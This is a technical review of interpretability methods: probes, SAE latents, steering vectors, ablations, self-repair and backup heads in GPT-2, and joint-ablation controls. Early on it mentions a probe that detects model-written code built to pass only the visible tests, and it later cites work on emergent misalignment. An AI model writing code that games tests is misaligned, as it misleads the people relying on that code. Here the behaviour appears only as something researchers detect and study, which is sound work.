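Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a similar gap between size and effect in steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's answers. They used gradients of multiple-choice scores to isolate the part of each vector to which those scores are most sensitive. This part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the measured effect, which was a push toward a particular answer letter. When they reassigned the letters, the vectors favoured the old letter more than the old meaning, so a direction can drive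 the output without controlling the concept that researchers used to find it.

A test on SAE latents also works only if the SAE captures the information the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried a second probe, which detects code written to pass only the visible tests, on Qwen3-8B. The SAE's reconstruction kept 26% of this probe's margin, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Removing the latents best aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on reconstructed activations and almost none on the original activations. The main results come from one model, one layer and one task, so it is unclear how far they generalise.

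### Null results in a reasoning model and a robot

A hierarchical reasoning model is a small recurrent network that repeatedly updates two internal states, a slow one and a fast one, instead of writing out its reasoning. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied 27-million-parameter versions that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes on the slow state's final activations identified the digit in a Sudoku cell with 99% accuracy, whether that digit broke the row rule with 88%, and whether the model's path through a maze was valid with 96%.

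Projecting out the probe directions had little effect on Sudoku or mazes, about the same as projecting out random directions. The states themselves did matter, since setting the slow state to zero at every step lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 19.3 percentage points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 points.

Some of the decoding results are weaker than they look. The model's final path was valid in about 92% of mazes, so a probe that always predicted "valid" would score about 92%. A probe predicted whether each Sudoku cell was correct with 82.5% accuracy, but the model filled in about 82% of cells correctly, so always predicting "correct" would score almost as well. The digit probe doesn't have this problem because it has ten possible outputs.

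The null result is also weak evidence that the model ignores the decoded information, because a newly fitted probe can usually still recover a variable after one probe direction is removed. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found this in 58 of 60 runs.

Another difficulty is that many probes can be about equally accurate. Removing a direction p of length 1 from a linear readout changes the output by −(w·p)(p·x), where w is again the list of readout weights. In the example network with a private noise variance of 0.01, a probe for z that averages x₁, x₂ and x₃ has an R² of 0.997, and one that uses only x₃ has an R² of 0.990. Removing the first probe's direction changes the output by an amount whose variance is 80% of the output's, while removing the second probe's direction has no effect on the output.

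Rodrigues and Kang trained each probe on the reasoning model from five random seeds, and the fitted directions varied. For the Sudoku probes, directions for the same target had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71. For the probes that predicted whether a maze cell was near the goal, the similarity in the slow state was 0.06, even though they reached 85% accuracy. Ablating one of these directions therefore tests only one of many possible decoders.

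They next removed the 50 most active SAE latents, which lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points. Removing 50 random latents lowered it by 3.40. They interpret this as evidence that the model distributes its computation across the state. However, in both conditions they set the chosen latents to zero, replaced the whole state with the SAE's reconstruction, and compared the result with the untouched model, so both drops include any damage from imperfect reconstruction.

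Two other results suggest the same problem. In the Sudoku dictionary, 1,799 of the 2,048 latents were active less than 0.1% of the time, so a random set of 50 would contain only about six that were active more often. In a version of the model trained with fuller gradients, the two removals lowered accuracy by 29.64 and 29.63 points. Such close agreement more likely reflects a shared reconstruction error than equally important latents. Reconstruction error alone doesn't explain every result, since removing 32 latents lowered accuracy by about 12 points in both conditions, while removing 50 lowered it by less than 4. Subtracting only the chosen latents' contributions, as Tiwari and colleagues did, would avoid the confound.

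Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, report another failed intervention, this time in π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They distinguish three properties:

- A variable is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new inputs of the same kind.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after a change to the inputs that determine the variable.
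- It is steerable if moving the activations along the probe's direction makes the model act as though the variable had changed.

In a robot-control model, a probe on the first layer of the language component predicted how much of a task was left, with an R² of 0.95. Its prediction barely changed when the researchers named a different object in the instruction, so it probably relied on the images alone. When they shifted the first layer's activations along a direction that indicated progress, by the equivalent of 20% more progress, the predictions of probes on later layers did not change and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. The experiment used five demonstrations and tested only that direction in the first layer, so the model could still use progress information in another form.

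### Predicting activations from features

Decoding one variable more accurately than another does not mean that it has more influence on the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Decodability* with wav2vec2, a speech model. In the model's basic version, a linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%. These accuracies are hard to compare because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes.

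Their encoding probe reverses the regression. It predicts the activations from several sets of features together, including acoustic measurements, speech sounds, speaker identity, grammar and word meaning. They measure each set's unique R², which here is the share of the activations' variance that the probe no longer explains when they drop the set and refit it.

By this measure the order reversed. Dropping the acoustic or speech-sound features raised the unexplained variance more than dropping speaker identity did, at every layer of both the basic model and a version trained to transcribe speech. In a version trained to identify speakers, speaker identity accounted for almost all of the explained variance in the top layers, although a probe could still recover speech sounds there with above-chance accuracy.

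The size of a feature set affects its score. When Shen and colleagues reduced the word-meaning features from 100 dimensions to 25, the features' measured contribution fell to 57% of its original value. Size is unlikely to explain the low score for speaker identity, which had one column per speaker, far more than the 25 acoustic measurements. Still, comparing the same feature set across models is safer than comparing different sets.

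The encoding probe does not measure which features the model uses, because the calculation does not include the model's output. Shen and colleagues call it observational for this reason. In the example network, z accounts for 63% of the total variance of the four features and the source of x₄ for 21%. Adding five more unread copies of z, each with independent noise, would change these shares to 73% and 9% without changing the readout. Conversely, the shares would not change if the network read x₃ instead of x₁. A variable can account for much of the activations' variance because many unused features carry it.

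### Motion and choice in area MT

Neuroscientists can compare a decoder for the stimulus with a decoder for the animal's choice. In *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recorded from area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion, in two monkeys. They recorded 583 units, each a neuron or a small cluster of neurons, over 71 sessions. The monkeys watched seven short pulses of motion and reported the overall direction with an eye movement.

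For each session, they fitted two logistic regression decoders to the same units' spike counts. One predicted the direction of motion, and the other predicted the monkey's choice on trials that repeated an identical stimulus with no net motion. The two decoders' weights had a correlation of only 0.146. How well a unit distinguished the two directions was correlated with its weight in the direction decoder (0.651) but barely with its weight in the choice decoder (0.039).

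The timing suggests that much of the choice signal followed the decision. The researchers made the motion stronger early or late in the sequence, and the monkeys came to rely more on the stronger part. In every condition, the choice signal peaked after the pulses the monkeys relied on most. It was also present after the motion stopped, when an observer could guess the choice from the population's activity more than 70% of the time. A choice decoder fitted to the whole viewing period therefore combines activity that may have influenced the decision with activity that reflects it.

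The low correlation between the weights does not by itself show that the signals are separate. In the example network, the best weights for decoding z and those for predicting the output correlate at −0.33, even though the network has no feedback. Estimation error also lowers the correlation in MT, because the repeated stimulus made up only 5% to 10% of a session's trials. And with about eight units per session, both regressions omitted most of the neurons the brain might use. Levi and colleagues did not alter neural activity in this study, so the timing is stronger evidence than the weights about what drove the choices.

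### What the four designs support together

The truth-probe, reasoning-model, encoding-probe and MT studies all give reason to doubt that a feature's importance to a decoder matches its importance to the system. They provide much less support for the claim that networks ignore decodable information. Only the truth-probe and reasoning-model studies edit the network. The truth-probe study, the clearer of the two, found that the probe direction affected the answers, while the reasoning-model result is compatible with either use or non-use. The encoding-probe study does not examine the output. In MT, even an accurate predictor of choice seems to partly reflect what happened after the decision. A decoder can therefore suggest features to test, particularly when the selection accounts for how active they are and how they vary together, but measuring the size of their effect requires an intervention.

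## Does removing features together reveal reliance that removing them singly hides?

Removing one feature leaves any other copies of its information in place. If later computation can use those copies instead, or if each feature contributes only a little, single ablations have small effects even when the network depends heavily on the group. Showing that reliance is distributed therefore requires removing the whole group in one run, called a joint ablation, and comparing the effect with those of removing its members one at a time.

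### Removing every direction a probe can find

Jiang illustrates the problem with a variable y that a network stores twice, so that its activations are h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first number, projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. The network now fails at its task if its later layers read the first number, but its accuracy does not change if they read the second. A large drop in accuracy still shows that the network relies on the removed direction, but the network may use y even if accuracy does not drop.

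The experiments used small transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (Mamba and a successor, which update a running summary of the text). Each network learned to track the parity of a string of bits, the product of a series of permutations or the nesting depth of brackets. These are the 60 runs mentioned earlier, four for each of 15 combinations of task and architecture. In the 58 runs where a refitted probe recovered, its accuracy came within 0.02 of the original.

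Jiang therefore used iterative nullspace projection, the procedure behind amnesic probing. Each step fits a new probe and replaces h with h − (h·p)p, where p is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. The steps stop when no probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. Jiang then projected out all the collected directions together in the running network and, for comparison, did the same with random subspaces of equal dimension. Loss is measured as a share of the network's above-chance accuracy, so a loss of 1 means the network performs at chance.

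In the example network, the two tests give different results for the earlier probe that reads z from x₃ alone. Removing its direction doesn't change the output, but with the usual private noise a new probe can still read z from x₁ + x₂ with an R² of 0.89. Projecting out the x₁ + x₂ direction as well removes the remaining linear information about z, and the output loses 82% of its variance. The removed subspace includes x₃, so this result doesn't show which removed directions the network relies on.

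A single projection can be enough, but only if it is along the vector of covariances between the features and z, which here is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 0). The weights of a fitted probe usually point in a different direction, because they also depend on how the features correlate with one another. This helps explain why the procedure often needed 70 or more directions in layers with 128 dimensions.

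On the parity and permutation tasks, removing one direction had reduced the small models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 4%. Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity. Removing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions led to drops of 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces.

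These last two figures are averages over four fine-tuning runs that varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The erasure was also incomplete. A new probe still identified the parity 54% of the time in Pythia and 64% in Mamba, compared with 50% for guessing, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. On the bracket task, erasing the random subspace alone caused a loss of 0.42 in Pythia, which makes the 0.92 loss from erasing the probe's subspace harder to interpret.

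One of the small Mamba models is an exception of the opposite kind. After 23 directions were removed, a linear probe for parity was close to chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. It presumably used information about parity in a nonlinear form, which this procedure can't rule out.

### When the damage should add up

Researchers often compare the damage from ablating features together with the total damage from ablating each one alone, and take a difference as evidence that the features interact. With squared error, correlation between the features can produce such a difference even if they don't interact.

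In the interventional variance game, x₁ and x₂ were each worth 0.23 of the output's variance alone and 0.82 together. These values are also the average squared changes in the output when we set one or both features to their means. The joint value is 1.8 times the sum of the single values, even though the readout is linear and the changes from removing each feature add up exactly on every input. The excess comes from squaring the combined change, which adds twice the covariance of the two separate changes.

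If n features have equal variances and equal weights, and every pair correlates at ρ, then

joint damage / summed single damage = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Removing ten near-duplicates together can therefore do almost ten times the sum of their individual damages, even if they don't interact. When the weights have opposite signs, the joint damage is less than the sum. For the output a − 0.8b, ablating a alone produces a squared error 2.8 times the output's variance, and ablating b alone produces 1.8 times, but ablating both produces an error equal to the variance. Removing b alone does more harm than removing both, because b normally cancels much of a.

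Averaging the change in the output without squaring it avoids this problem. If the effect of removing the features together then differs from the sum of their separate effects, the features combine nonlinearly or one affects another. The difference still doesn't show whether they are redundant. Suppose a and b are exact copies of a variable that is either 0 or 1, and ablating a copy sets it to zero. Consider three readouts on inputs where the variable is 1.

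| Output | Loss without a | Loss without b | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Smaller of a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three networks behave identically on natural inputs, and the copies are equally redundant in all of them. But the loss from removing both copies together is larger than the sum of the losses from removing each alone in the first network, which needs only one of the copies. It is equal to the sum in the second network and smaller in the third, which needs both. The joint loss can also be smaller than the sum because the performance measure cannot fall any further, as when accuracy is already at chance.

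### Backups that single ablations miss

Language models have components that behave like the copies in the first row. When researchers ablate an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), later components often change in ways that make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it by comparing a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, with how much that score falls when the head is ablated. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

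Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several families of models. It was usually partial, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the activations, so the division amplifies whatever is left. Another part came from neurons that normally cancel some of the output of earlier components, and that cancel less when this output is smaller. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

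The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three primary heads help produce the correct name, Mary. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin by which the correct name outscored the other name. Removing all three primary heads lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the primary and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

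Gong and colleagues prove that tests on the intact network can miss a backup completely. Let q be 1 while the primary heads work and 0 after their removal. Unit b is a backup and unit n is irrelevant, both have an activation of 1, and the output is

y = q + (1 − q)·b

While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b does. Units b and n then have the same activation, the same gradient (zero) and the same effect when ablated (none), so no score computed from these measurements can distinguish them. After the primary heads are removed, the output equals b, so removing b destroys it, while removing n still changes nothing. In the earlier case of exact duplicates, editing one feature could distinguish networks A and B even though recordings could not. Here, single edits to the intact network cannot distinguish b from n either.

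Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the primary set S present and once with S removed. The score of candidate u is the growth in its effect:

score(u) = E(z_S − z_S,u) − E(z₀ − z_u)

z₀ is the list of logits from the intact model, and the subscripts on the other terms show which components were removed. E measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across tokens, weighted by the model's original token probabilities and averaged over inputs, so shifting every logit equally does not affect E. The change in u's effect on the logits exactly equals the sum of its interactions with the members of S, including interactions among three or more components. This method needs two runs per candidate, far fewer than testing every combination separately.

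The score also avoids the problem with squared error, because it compares outputs before squaring. In the example network, ablating x₂ changes the output by the same amount whether or not x₁ is present, so x₂ scores zero no matter how strongly it correlates with x₁.

Among 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the score picked out the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94. The best score computed from the intact model reached 0.67, and the size of each head's effect after the removal, without the subtraction, reached 0.76. To test whether other, comparable damage would expose the same heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primary set in depth and in the disruption they caused. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUROC of 0.40.

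Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads do the repairing. They removed the primary heads but held the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that these couldn't respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups and 0.27 when they held random heads. The larger loss for the selected heads suggests that the documented list is missing some of the heads that take part in the repair.

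The method is much less informative outside this case. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the score agreed with an independent measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to know the primary set in advance, and a distributed mechanism may have no obvious one.

### Couplings that exist before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a component can act as a backup without switching on after a failure. A small linear circuit shows how. Let c and d both equal z, let a later unit compute r = d − c, and let the output be c + r. On natural inputs r is always zero, so it looks dormant and removing it has no effect. If we remove c, r still computes d − c, which now equals z, so the output stays the same. If we remove both c and r, the output becomes zero.

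Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ablating a neuron gives only one altered state, so the researchers varied its activation continuously:

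a(λ) = m − (λ/2)·Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and its partner, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original. The dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements and −1 when it takes its partner's value.

At each dose they measured how much a later neuron or direction r contributed to the correct verdict. A component that switches on after a failure should contribute a constant amount until the signal falls past some level, and then more. A fixed coupling should give a straight line:

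contribution of r = own_r + γ_r·λ

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning that their support for the verdict rose as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights. One Gemma neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

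They also applied the method to GPT-2 small's name-completion task. Seven of the ten documented heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well, since the backups' contribution increased gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the primary heads. The formula in their proof also has a fixed coupling, because b contributes (1 − q)·b, which is linear in q. The two papers disagree mainly about how to describe the components. In both accounts, removing r or c alone can have little effect even though the output depends on the pair.

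On the dose account, setting a neuron to a value v amounts to a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ, which varies between pairs of statements and is largest for pairs with a small contrast Δ. Two studies that zero the same neuron on different prompts may therefore be testing quite different interventions, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

In models with two core neurons, changing both moved the later directions more than changing either one alone. At low doses, the joint response exceeded the sum of the separate responses. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the second neuron still carries when only the first is changed, so the core itself is partly redundant.

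The evidence covers one kind of judgement at one position in the text, plus the GPT-2 task. The researchers chose the later directions because those directions promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the high proportion of counterweights may not hold for other directions. A straight line fits the responses only within the natural range of the core's activation, and they level off beyond it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

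### Controls for joint ablations

A joint ablation disturbs the network more than a single one does, so the extra damage might reflect only the size of the disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on an image classifier that alternates between groups of Mamba blocks and groups of attention blocks. Replacing a block's output with its mean changes the network's activations. As a control, they applied the same change with its channels shuffled. This null has the same size and location as the original change but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

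For single blocks in the smallest model, the real ablation and the null did almost the same damage on 50,000 images. The average difference in accuracy was 0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.044 points in the null's direction to 0.016 points in the other. Judging by single ablations, what these blocks compute would hardly seem to matter. Removing whole groups gave a very different result:

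| Blocks removed | Accuracy lost (points) | Relative to summed single losses | Accuracy lost with null | Null relative to its own sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

The table uses one shared channel shuffle for all the blocks in a stage of the network, which preserves how the real changes line up. If each block gets its own shuffle, the changes no longer point in related directions and partly average out. With separate shuffles, the null for the attention blocks caused a drop of only 4.2 points instead of 7.8. The same alignment made the joint squared error in the example network exceed the sum of the individual errors, so a control for a group of redundant features should preserve it.

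The result held in all three model sizes. The loss from removing every block of one type together was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block singly, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for the aligned nulls. The groups therefore carry information the network needs that single ablations mostly miss.

For pairs of blocks, the evidence is weaker. Nine of 66 pairs did significantly more damage together than separately, and in all nine, both blocks were of the same type. But when Kousar and Zia compared the four strongest pairs with aligned nulls, only one still showed a significant excess. Without the shared shuffle, all four would have looked like evidence of specific compensation. The contrast between Mamba and attention is also uncertain, because the Mamba blocks always come first within a stage, so the difference could be due to depth.

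Controls for subspaces have a similar problem. *Refit the Probe* used random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, and Tiwari and colleagues matched random latents only by number. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains why such matching is incomplete. A random subspace of k dimensions in a d-dimensional layer captures about k/d of the activations' squared size, whereas a subspace chosen because the model uses it can capture much more. Removing the chosen subspace might therefore do more damage because it removes more activity. For single directions, Jiang also compared the probe with random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Removing those did at most 0.004 of damage, so variance alone did not explain the cases where removing a single direction had a large effect. For whole subspaces, random subspaces with similar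 variance would be a stronger control than ones matched only by dimension.

With SAE latents, reconstruction error can add to the damage, as it may have done in the hierarchical reasoning model. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing a reconstruction that lacks a latent with the SAE's full reconstruction instead of with the original activations. This works as well for a set of latents as for one.

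### Joint ablations with small effects

When a joint ablation does little damage, the group may contain the wrong features. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small's activations in the name-completion task and found latents that respond when a particular name is the correct answer. Removing one of them lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts with that answer and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing the 15 most selective latents together lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts.

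This joint ablation is weak evidence for Munigety's conclusion that the network has redundant pathways for the task, though the conclusion may well be right, given the backup heads. The latents respond to different names, so they are not copies of one another. On a prompt whose answer is Mary, removing the latents for Tom and Jane takes away little that matters. The average drop of 0.38 is about what we would expect if just over half of the prompts each lost one relevant latent. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because a margin of 3.7 can fall by 0.67 without changing the answer.

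A better test would remove everything in the layer that represents one name and then measure the effect only on prompts whose answer is that name. The 15 latents explained 31% of the variance of the activations, while the full SAE explained more than 99%, so the same names could easily appear elsewhere in the layer. Selectivity was also a poor guide to which latents to remove, because among the ten tested individually, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56).

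Other researchers infer redundancy when removing features together has less effect than the sum of removing each one alone. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. He removed SAE latents linked to the same biological pathway and measured how latents in a later layer changed. The joint effect was 0.74 of the sum for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Of 5,000 joint effects on later latents, 94.1% were below the sum and seven were above it. Removing a third latent usually added almost nothing once the first two were gone, which Kendiukhov interprets as a sign that each latent carries a copy of the same information.

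If the copies were alternatives, as in GPT-2's backup heads, removing them together should have had a larger effect than the sum of the single removals. A smaller effect fits a network that needs all of its copies, or later latents that reach zero after the first removal and can't fall further. It would also fit latents that carry different information but are useful only together. The one triple that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the same-pathway triples, although latents from different pathways should overlap less.

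The unit of measurement could also produce ratios like these. Elsewhere in the study, Kendiukhov expresses effects as Cohen's d, an average change divided by a standard deviation. Suppose the ratios also use Cohen's d, and the standard deviation is that of the changes across cells. If two latents have equal, independent effects that add up, removing both doubles the average change but multiplies the standard deviation by √2. The joint d is then 0.71 of the sum of the single d values for two latents and 0.58 for three, close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. Comparing the average changes before dividing by the standard deviation would show whether the joint effects fall short of the sum of the single effects.
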